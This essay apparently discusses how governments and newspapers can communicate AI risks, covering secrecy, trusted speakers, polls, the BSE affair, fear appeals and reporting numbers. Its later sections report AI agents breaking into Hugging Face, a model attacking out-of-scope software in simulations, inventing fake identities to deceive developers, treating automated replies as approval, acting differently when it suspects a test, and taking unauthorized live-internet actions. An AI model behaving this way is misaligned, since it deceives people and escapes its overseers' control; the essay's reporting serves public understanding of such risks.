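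These results depend on strong assumptions: the first AI decides everything, all teams are equally hostile to each other, and each calculates its best response. The model also leaves out regulators who could punish a reckless team and voters who could demand a law. It gives companies a reason to be careful about announcing how close they are to a breakthrough, and it may support OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to withhold their discovery dates. But because the information it considers is about capability rather than accidents, it gives them no reason to hide a safety failure. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which matters because lower enmity always reduces the danger in their model.

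### What secrecy can hide

People who want to withhold a fact may be protecting themselves. In 1948 a US Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia, killing nine people, including civilians who were working on secret electronic equipment. Three widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying its release would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. A daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified text in 2000. It described an aircraft that lacked the heat shields the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires, and revealed little about the secret equipment. The families went back to court and lost, because judges thought the Air Force could have made its original secrecy claim in good faith.

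Similar facts about AI have also come out late. OpenAI did not publish the alerts its staff missed before the Hugging Face break-in until late August, although they would have been of little use to an attacker. Delay also lets the error continue. Bostrom argues that the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan lasted longer because leaders did not want to admit defeat.

Defenders of secrecy can fairly say that outsiders often cannot tell which details are dangerous. A reporter may not realize that a harmless-looking file name shows an attacker where to start. Officials and company engineers usually judge this better than the press does. They are worse placed to judge whether the public needs to know about their own mistakes, because they have an interest in hiding them. Editors are biased toward publishing, since they gain from a scoop.

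Governments and newspapers therefore both need a reviewer who understands the danger and gains nothing from publishing or withholding. A government could use a judge or an inspector general with the right clearance, and a newspaper could ask an outside security researcher. The reviewer has to read the document and ask which reason for secrecy applies to each passage. If someone had done this in the B-29 case, where the Supreme Court ruled without reading the document, the Air Force could have blacked out anything about the equipment and given the widows the page about the heat shields.

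## Choosing who speaks: whom the public believes

Once officials or editors decide what to publish, they need to choose who will say it. People may accept a warning from one speaker and ignore the same warning from another.

### Trust and trustworthiness

An audience's trust in a speaker is different from the speaker's trustworthiness. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* deal with this difference, argues that people do well to trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else, so it makes little sense to want more trust in general.

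A speaker needs both competence and honest motives. A developer's chief engineer knows more about an unreleased model than any outsider, but may own shares in the company. A family doctor has no shares but probably doesn't know how the model behaves.

Either weakness can make a statement worthless. For example, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe, and then hear someone call it safe. How much more confident the reader should become depends on how often that speaker would call an unsafe model safe.

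| Speaker | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is unsafe | Reader's new estimate that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Honest official with no access to the model | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Independent tester with access | 90% | 20% | 82% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. The executive and the official are almost equally useless. Access to the model would fix this for the official but not for the executive.

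Readers would learn more from the executive's warning than from her reassurance. She calls the model unsafe 10% of the time when it is unsafe and 5% of the time when it is safe, so her warning should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 67%. If she finds that frightening statements attract investors, she will issue more false warnings, and the difference between what readers learn from her warnings and her reassurances will shrink.

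### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge danger, argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave four reasons. Accidents and lies are visible events, while good management mostly results in nothing happening. Bad events also weigh more heavily in people's judgement than good ones, and people find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Finally, distrust reinforces itself, because people avoid an institution they distrust and put the worst interpretation on what it does next.

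His own evidence came from 103 college students, who rated how 45 imaginary news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. The only good event with a strong effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

Later studies complicate the claim. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They found the same overall asymmetry, but people's reactions depended heavily on what they already thought of the food. Cvetkovich and colleagues had found in 2002 that people who trusted the nuclear industry judged both good and bad news about it more favorably. People can therefore keep their trust through a good deal of bad news,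 or their distrust through good news.

Slovic's claim probably holds best for institutions that people already suspect, including AI companies. A reputable university laboratory can probably survive a mistake it corrects quickly. His students' answers also suggest that people respond more to outsiders with real power than to an institution's praise of its own record. For AI, the equivalent would be an outside board that could stop a release.

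### Whom Americans believe about AI

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, found that Americans trusted university AI researchers most for guidance on AI safety. Other trusted sources included international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents trusted nobody.

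The sponsor, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, is itself a nonprofit, so it benefits when the public prefers academics and nonprofits to companies. The questionnaire described superhuman AI and critics' warnings of "extreme risks", which may have made some respondents warier of developers. The ranking could still be correct, but a survey by a neutral sponsor would be better evidence.

The differences between groups are more useful to a communicator than the ranking. Bryson Gillette scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. People with low scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers, so company statements are best received by the people least able to check them. Distrust of everyone was high both among people with high scores (26%) and among those who said they knew nothing about AI (31%).

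Americans have little trust in their government as a source of information in general. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a survey by Proof Strategies, a public relations firm, in which 31% of Americans trusted information from the US government. Local television was the most trusted source at 51%, followed by local newspapers at 47%, national newspapers at 39% and AI searches at 37%. The survey took place in November 2025, around the end of the longest federal shutdown in American history, which may have lowered the government's figure.

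The press therefore has an advantage over the American government at this step, though national newspapers lead officials by only eight points. Local stations rarely investigate AI companies themselves. A newspaper or agency with an important finding could offer them the documents and an expert to interview, and would probably reach people who would not believe the newspaper or agency itself.

The public trusts leaders of AI companies even less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 45% of Americans had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot.

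Politicians are weak messengers too. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults said they could trust neither party, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

The nonprofit Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none that companies could develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, compares countries using surveys by Pew and the market research company Ipsos.

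| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | Whom do you most trust for guidance on AI safety? | University AI researchers lead; one in five trust nobody |
| Proof Strategies | 10–14 November 2025; 1,501 US adults | Do you trust this source to provide reliable information? | Local television 51%, US government 31% |
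| Pew | February 2026; 5,119 US adults | How confident are you that the US government can regulate AI effectively? | 67% little or not at all |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | Which party do you trust to do a better job handling AI? | 39% neither |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | 74% not so much or none |
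| Ipsos | 21 March–4 April 2025; 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | 54% on average, 31% in the US |
| Pew | Spring 2025; 25 countries | Do you trust the EU, the US or China to regulate AI effectively? | Medians: EU 53%, US 37%, China 27% |

The questions are given in plain language and may differ slightly from the pollsters' wording. The Next Web notes that some attitude figures in Pew's 2026 report come from earlier surveys, so the 67% may date from before February.

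### Trust to regulate is not trust to inform

Most of these polls asked whether people trust someone to regulate or handle AI, not whether they believe what that person or institution tells them. A voter who has watched Congress fail to pass an AI law may doubt that it ever will, yet still believe a federal laboratory's account of how a model behaved in a test. Another may think that officials could regulate AI well but that they hide bad news. The Pew figure of 67% includes both kinds of people, so an agency cannot use it to estimate how many would believe its report.

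Only the first two surveys in the table included questions about informing people, and the second was not about AI. An agency that wants to know whether people would believe its warnings about AI agents therefore has to ask them.

Comparing polls over time is also risky. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, while Pew found 44% at about the same time. Most of the 13-point gap must come from differences in wording and method. An editor who compared Pew's 44% with its later finding that 67% had little or no confidence could easily report a collapse in trust that never happened.

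The polls partly reflect whether a person's own party is in office. In Pew's March 2025 survey, two months after President Trump returned to the White House, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats.

People outside the United States often trust their governments much more than Americans do. In the Ipsos survey, trust ranged from 31% in the US to 81% in Singapore, with Japan at 32%, Great Britain at 39% and Indonesia at 76%. High trust can reflect good government, but it can also reflect a weak opposition or people's reluctance to criticize the state to a stranger.

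Stanford HAI also reports that Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI (43%) almost as much as they trusted their own government. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting of it, and Greeks and Italians among the least. If people's trust in a body to regulate AI carries over even partly to trust in what it tells them, a warning meant for many countries would be more widely believed from a European or international body than from the US or Chinese government.

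Trust is also linked to what people want from the law. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that those with more trust in government were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those with more trust in AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, so trust could shape views on regulation or the reverse. The findings still give agencies and companies a political reason to want the public's trust, whether or not they have earned it.

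### What reassurance cost the British government

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. A government-appointed panel of scientists reported in 1989 that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health. It added that if this was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". Ministers and officials often repeated the first statement without the second. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

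On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE. Other European countries stopped buying British beef within days. Britain slaughtered millions of cattle at a cost of billions of pounds, and the human disease has killed 178 people there.

A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the British government had not lied about BSE ("mad cow disease"). Ministers believed that the risk to humans was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it told them about other risks too.

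The ministers' motives were mixed, since one ministry looked after both the beef industry and consumers. But their main mistake was to sound more certain than their scientists. Officials and journalists can make the same mistake with AI by dropping the qualifiers from a careful statement. In their December notice on encryption, American agencies ruled out only an "immediate and widespread threat". If a politician repeats this as "no threat" and an attack follows, people will blame the agencies as well.

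The British government created the Food Standards Agency in 2000, separated it from the agriculture ministry and had its board meet in public. The agency's own surveys found that confidence in it grew during its early years. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic readings of Slovic on whether lost trust can be rebuilt, although the government had to create a new institution to rebuild it.

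### What openness costs

Officials who fear that candour will put people off are partly right. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about an imaginary vaccine. Some read vague, reassuring text, while others read specific text that disclosed either good or bad features.

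People who read about a vaccine's bad features were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

The researchers asked people about an imaginary vaccine right after they read about it, so the experiments cannot show how people would decide about a real one or whether the extra trust would have lasted until the next health campaign. They do show that one message can both raise trust and lower acceptance, so an agency that judges its honesty by immediate compliance will conclude that honesty failed even when it raised trust.

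If an agency reports that a popular AI agent sometimes sends money to the wrong account, fewer people will let the agent handle their money. The agency may want this result, whereas it would not want a fall in vaccination. Candour does harm when it puts people off a product that is beneficial on balance, such as a hospital's diagnostic model that makes occasional mistakes but still outperforms the staff. The agency should then publish the error rates of both the model and the staff.

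### President Trump's "hoax" statement

On 14 September 2026, President Trump attacked warnings about AI in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with climate change and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*).

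Trump gave several reasons for opposing restrictions. He said that America was well ahead of China, that "whoever wins AI wins", and that a slowdown would waste the lead. He also said that data centres make people and states wealthy, and asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. He added that "we have to be a little bit careful", but said this did not mean stopping an industry. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

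The first two reasons are policy arguments that may justify taking a risk but don't help establish whether it exists. Trump's question about the chief executives is relevant to whether the risk exists. A statement against the speaker's own interest is usually better evidence than one that serves it, yet he treated their request for regulation as grounds for suspicion. His suspicion would make sense if large companies wanted rules that only they could afford to follow.

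Calling something a hoax also implies deliberate deception, in this case that the people giving warnings know their warnings are false. Trump applied the word to "the whole thing", which includes both disputed predictions of human extinction and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He could reasonably have said that he found the predictions unconvincing, since nobody can test them, but OpenAI and two outside groups had already published detailed reports on how the break-in happened.

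Trump has a stake in the answer because, Basu says, he sees the AI boom, with its data centres and rising share prices, as his own achievement. Huang has a stake because he sells the chips that the boom depends on. The people giving warnings, who include companies that sell AI and nonprofits that raise money to oppose it, have stakes too. A reader who discounts one side for its interests should also discount the other, and then look at the reports on the incidents.

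According to CNA, the administration's Super Intelligence Force demanded in October that companies disclose AI incidents, and at a meeting on 12 November it discussed how to encourage critical sectors, including banking, energy and emergency services, to report AI-powered cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* mentions this meeting alongside the September call and notes that the administration had still not announced mandatory reporting.

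Trump can defend both positions if he meant only that robots will not take over the world, but many people will have heard a broader claim. A bank manager who believed him in September has less reason to act on a federal warning about AI agents. The next official reassurance is also less credible to a manager who thought he was wrong.

Polls cannot show whether the statement reduced trust in him. Two weeks after it, 31% of Americans approved of how he was dealing with AI, according to Labow, and 67% disapproved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a University of Massachusetts poll cited by IBTimes UK, 23% said he had handled AI well and 57% said poorly. Both polls asked about his overall record on AI, which people may have disliked before he said anything about a hoax.

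### Choosing a speaker

Officials and editors should usually let an independent scientist explain the evidence. The scientist needs access to the model or the records, and the right to publish without approval. A famous professor who has seen neither the model nor the records is in the same position as the honest official in the invented example. Independence is worth checking, since AI researchers at universities may take grants, computing time or consulting fees from the companies they discuss.

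Officials should still speak about decisions that only they can make, such as whether to close a website or change a rule. If a minister announces the decision and a scientist presents the evidence separately, the scientist can later correct the evidence without appearing to attack the minister.

A joint statement helps when its signatories have different interests and have each checked the facts. In the invented example, one independent tester raised the reader's estimate that the model was safe from 50% to 82%. A second, equally reliable tester working separately would raise it to 95%. If both had only read the same summary from the developer, the second signature would barely change the estimate.

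The December statement by OpenAI and Anthropic on encryption met this standard moderately well. The companies compete and had worked separately, but both sell AI, so people who distrust the leaders of AI companies may doubt both. An academic cryptographer who had examined the methods in confidence would have been a valuable third signatory. Likewise, if a Democrat and a Republican issue a warning together, the 44% of Americans who trust one party or the other on AI might believe it.

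Speakers should also declare their interests where the audience will see them, in the statement itself or beside the quotation. But declaring an interest is not enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough and made worse estimates. Editors who have the choice should therefore quote a scientist with no shares in AI companies rather than one who declares them.

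Some people will trust none of these speakers. For them, an agency or newspaper can publish the original test records and emails, with dangerous details removed, and explain how to check the main claim against those documents. Few people will check, but those who do may be the only people their friends believe.

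## Writing and testing a warning

People can misunderstand a warning even when they trust its source. A writer can make this less likely by learning what readers already believe, telling them what they can do, stating the numbers plainly and testing the draft.

### What the audience already believes

Readers fit a new fact into the picture they already have of how a danger arises. Psychologists call this picture a mental model. If it is wrong, a true sentence can lead the reader to a false conclusion. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2002), in *Risk Communication*, set out a way to find such errors before writing anything:

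1. Specialists draw a diagram of what causes the danger and what reduces it.
2. Researchers interview 20 to 30 people from the audience. They start with an open request, such as "Tell me about radon", and at first ask only about what the person mentions, so that they don't plant ideas.
3. They turn the beliefs they heard into a questionnaire for a larger sample, to learn how common each one is.
4. The writer compares the answers with the diagram and drafts a message about the gaps and errors that would change somebody's decision.
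5. New readers try the draft, and the writer revises it.

The researchers developed the method partly on radon. Some people they interviewed thought radioactive gas would contaminate a house permanently, but radon decays within days, and a contractor can stop more from building up. A homeowner who believes the damage is permanent has little reason to pay for a test, however accurate the leaflet's figures are. When the team tested a US government booklet on radon, about half the readers could not say how to fix a house with high radon levels.

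In interviews about AI agents, some people would probably say that programmers write every rule a model follows. Someone who believes this will assume that if an agent breaks into a system, a person ordered it to, or that a programmer can just delete the faulty line. A sentence or two on how training works would correct both assumptions. Other people get their idea of AI from films. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films such as *The Terminator* help audiences imagine loss of control but distort what AI can do.

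The full method takes months, so it suits a government campaign better than a newsroom. A reporter can do a rough version in an afternoon by asking five people outside the office what they think an AI agent is.

### Why some dangers feel larger

Slovic studied why people fear some dangers far more than the number of deaths would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that people's ratings of many hazards mostly reflect two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. Unfamiliarity is high when a danger is new, invisible, poorly understood by scientists and slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

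In one comparison, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th, because their rankings closely followed the number of deaths each one caused per year.

Loss of control over AI would probably score high on both dimensions. Bad medical advice from a chatbot would score much lower, because bad advice is familiar and people feel able to ignore it. A writer can therefore describe loss of control in flat language and still alarm people, but may need to cite a real patient's injury before readers take bad medical advice seriously.

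Dread of a risk can be reasonable, and officials should not treat it as an error to correct with facts. A count of past deaths leaves out disasters that have not happened yet, and people can reasonably care whether they chose a risk. Slovic also pointed out that an accident can matter as a signal. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, but many Americans took it as evidence that the operators did not understand their own technology. The Hugging Face break-in raised a similar question about OpenAI, and an official who says only that nobody was hurt does not answer it.

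### Giving people something to do

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential account of how people respond to frightening messages. In her model, people first judge how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them, and they ignore the message if they see little threat. If the threat frightens them, they judge whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they can do something effective try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting the speaker.

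*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with milder messages or none. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a frightening message would respond more strongly than one who didn't about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was 0.43 when the message included advice on what to do and 0.21 when it did not.

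Advice therefore roughly doubled the effect, as Witte would expect. But frightening messages without advice still worked a little on average, which counts against her prediction that they make people defensive. Individuals can reduce only some of the dangers of frontier AI, and the studies are a weaker guide to the rest, because many of them dealt with health, where a remedy usually exists.

| Danger | What a person can do | What takes a political decision |
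|---|---|---|
| A scammer imitates a relative's voice | Hang up and call back on a known number | Duties on banks and phone companies |
| An AI agent makes a payment nobody wanted | Give it a card with a low limit and require approval for each payment | Rules on who bears the loss |
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice | Check with a pharmacist or doctor, and call an ambulance for chest pain | Standards for medical claims |
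| Criminals use AI to break into accounts | Install updates, use passkeys and keep a backup | Security duties on companies that hold personal data |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Almost nothing before an outbreak | Testing and safeguards before release |
| A developer loses control of a model | Almost nothing | Testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers |

For the last two dangers, a warning should recommend political action. A household tip would make the warning more comfortable to read, but it would mislead people about who controls the danger. "Contact your representative" is not much better by itself. A useful warning names the decision, the person who will make it, the date and how to reach them. For example, a British reader could ask their MP why developers are allowed to refuse to let the government test their models.

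The press has more freedom than the government to call for political action. US law limits federal agencies' use of public money for campaigns that urge citizens to lobby Congress. An agency can explain what a bill would change and how to respond to a consultation, while a newspaper's editorial page can also tell readers which side to take.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) included advice with its warning in December 2026, after government tests showed that new models were much better at hacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organizations to fix weaknesses within hours, keep tested backups and take offline any old system they could not repair or monitor. He acknowledged that the advice was not new and that only the urgency had changed. An IT manager could start on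 that list the same morning, but someone with only a home laptop would need a shorter one.

### Numbers and uncertainty

Readers need to know what a percentage is a percentage of. In a survey published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Many Europeans thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. New York was the only city where most people chose the forecasters' meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Similarly, if an official announces that a model has "a 29% attack rate", readers may think this means 29% of users or 29% of tasks. Writing "in 29 of every 100 test runs" avoids this confusion.

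A writer comparing two figures should use the same base for both. "29 in 100 against 6 in 100" is easier to follow than "1 in 3 against 1 in 16". The writer should also give the figures, not just their ratio. A ratio of about 4.6 describes both 29.2% against 6.3% and 4.6 in a million against 1 in a million.

A result from a limited number of runs also needs a range. Suppose a laboratory tested two models 48 times each and counted 14 attacks by one and 3 by the other, which gives those same percentages. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of 18% to 43% for the first model's true rate and 2% to 17% for the second's. The ranges do not overlap, so the first model is very probably worse, but "29.2%" sounds much more precise than it is. With 480 runs and the same percentages, the first range would shrink to between 25% and 33%.

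Reporters sometimes choose the most extreme figure in a range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the model's fastest time in its headline. The median run took about 15 hours, a figure that appears further down in the article. The test was Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected to hold out much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is impressive but does not prove that it always succeeds. A model that fails one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of 12 successes in a row.

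No such calculation covers the difference between a test and real life, so the writer has to explain that uncertainty in words. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences in this case: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

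*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. One ran on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made the figure seem less certain, as it should, and reduced trust only slightly. A vague statement that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more. People may react differently to a frightening warning than to unemployment statistics, but these results give an agency little reason to leave out a range.

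Words such as "likely" are also a problem, because readers attach different numbers to them. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. An agency that uses such a scale in public should print the numbers beside the words, since few readers will look them up.

### Three versions of one warning

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that is easy to misreport. The agents had a security task, and AISI watched whether they attacked software outside the task's scope. The test ran in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking.

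*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended in a successful supply-chain attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol managed one in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In such an attack, the intruder corrupts software that other people rely on, so that the damage spreads to them. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

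A bad headline might read:

> Rogue AI defies orders and attacks the internet in a third of tests

The model attacked an imitation of the internet, so "attacks the internet" is false. "A third" inflates 29.2%. "Defies orders" is partly true but misleading beside that figure. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope, the model still attacked other targets, but only occasionally. GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. That behaviour is worrying, but "rogue" describes it poorly. The headline also omits that the filters were off.

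An over-reassuring statement might read:

> GPT-6 Astra is safe to use. The attacks happened only in a simulation, and the public version has safeguards that stop them.

The test did not show that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI said that the safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but did not say that they succeed.

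The phrase "only in a simulation" is also too reassuring, because other models have done similar things outside simulations. In July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

A sound version might read:

> **AI model attacked software outside its task in 29% of simulated tests**
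>
> The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with its filters against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on software outside its task in about 29 of every 100 runs, compared with about 6 of every 100 for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not affect any real system, and the public version has safeguards designed to block such attacks. The institute says the model might attempt them outside a simulation, but the test cannot measure how often, partly because the model may behave differently when it detects that a situation isn't real. If you use an AI agent, you can give it access only to the accounts it needs and have it ask you before it pays for, publishes or deletes anything.

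The headline can mention the simulation in one word. The first paragraph states who ran the test, what the conditions were and what the percentages refer to. It also gives the older model's result so readers can see the change. "Software that its task did not cover" replaces "out of scope", which only security testers would understand.

The second paragraph covers how the model's awareness of simulations could bias the result in either direction, which the percentages don't show. The model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or it might behave better because it suspects a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised the latter worry when OpenAI released the model.

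The advice at the end suits people who use agents. A writer addressing voters should replace it with a fact about the law, such as "OpenAI agreed to this test, but no British law required it to."

Neither AISI's title nor Help Net Security's headline is ideal for a general audience. AISI's title, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, is accurate and mentions the simulation, and the line below it compares the model with earlier ones. But "unsanctioned supply-chain attacks" is specialist language. Help Net Security's headline is livelier and easier to read, but less accurate because it leaves out the simulation. The article's second paragraph explains that the test touched no live system, which people who see only the headline in a social media feed will miss.

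### Experiments on AI messages

Researchers have begun to test which AI warnings work, though they define "work" differently. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

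Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction and other existential risks scored lowest. The messages about children scored about equally well regardless of wording. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored low enough to pull down its theme's average. With only three messages per theme, the ranking partly depends on how well the team happened to write each one.

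This kind of forced choice also shows only which messages people prefer, not how many people each one persuades. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the results. The success of the jobs messages also needs careful interpretation, because people in focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely connected the worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

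The result for extinction is surprising at first, since people should dread it more than almost anything. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to relate the danger to, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. Another explanation, based on Witte's model, is that people may dread extinction but doubt that a petition would prevent it.

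Some critics also object that extinction warnings distract the public from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in preregistered online experiments (they recorded their plans before collecting the data) with 10,800 people. People who read about existential risks became more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They remained more worried about present harms than about existential risks.

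The finding removes one argument against publishing warnings about the distant future. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Readers can worry about both, but editors with limited front-page space and parliaments with limited debating time still have to choose between them, and the experiments did not test how they do so.

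The third experiment came closest to measuring whether a warning helps people use AI well. Chatbots usually carry a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this notice with fuller warnings in a preregistered experiment on 500 American adults. One group saw only the short notice. The other four saw cards describing particular risks, each with an example conversation. The cards covered either general risks or risks to health, and came with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Everyone then watched a chatbot answer five health questions.

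| Result, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Short notice | Fuller warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use one | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fuller warnings clearly lowered trust, by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health cards lowered it more than the general ones. People's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot fell slightly, but that drop could easily be chance. Explaining the causes of errors had no clear effect on trust or confidence.

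The effects of the warnings varied with how much people knew about AI. People who knew more were more confident after the fuller warnings than similar people who had seen only the short notice. People who knew less lost more trust and became no surer of when to use a chatbot. The warnings made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but people still preferred the chatbot for company when lonely. An agency worried about lonely users would therefore need a different message.

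Confidence is an imperfect measure of understanding, since the short-notice group may have been confident and wrong. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether anyone's decisions were good. The result is not strong evidence against the mental models method either, which also tries to explain how dangers arise. The risks on the cards came from lists researchers had written for other specialists, whereas Morgan and Fischhoff would have started by interviewing the cards' intended readers.

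### Mobilizing people and informing them

A message can mobilize people without informing them. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure what respondents learned, and a false message about jobs might have scored just as well as a true one. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, but acknowledge that such a story leads people to believe these deaths are more common than they may be. A campaign that relied on this effect would leave people more confident than the evidence supports, even if it led to a good law.

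The case for such campaigns is that politicians will do little about a subject the public ignores. Trippenbach and colleagues add that a law passed to protect children could require testing and independent audits, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that legislators might instead settle for age limits on chatbots.

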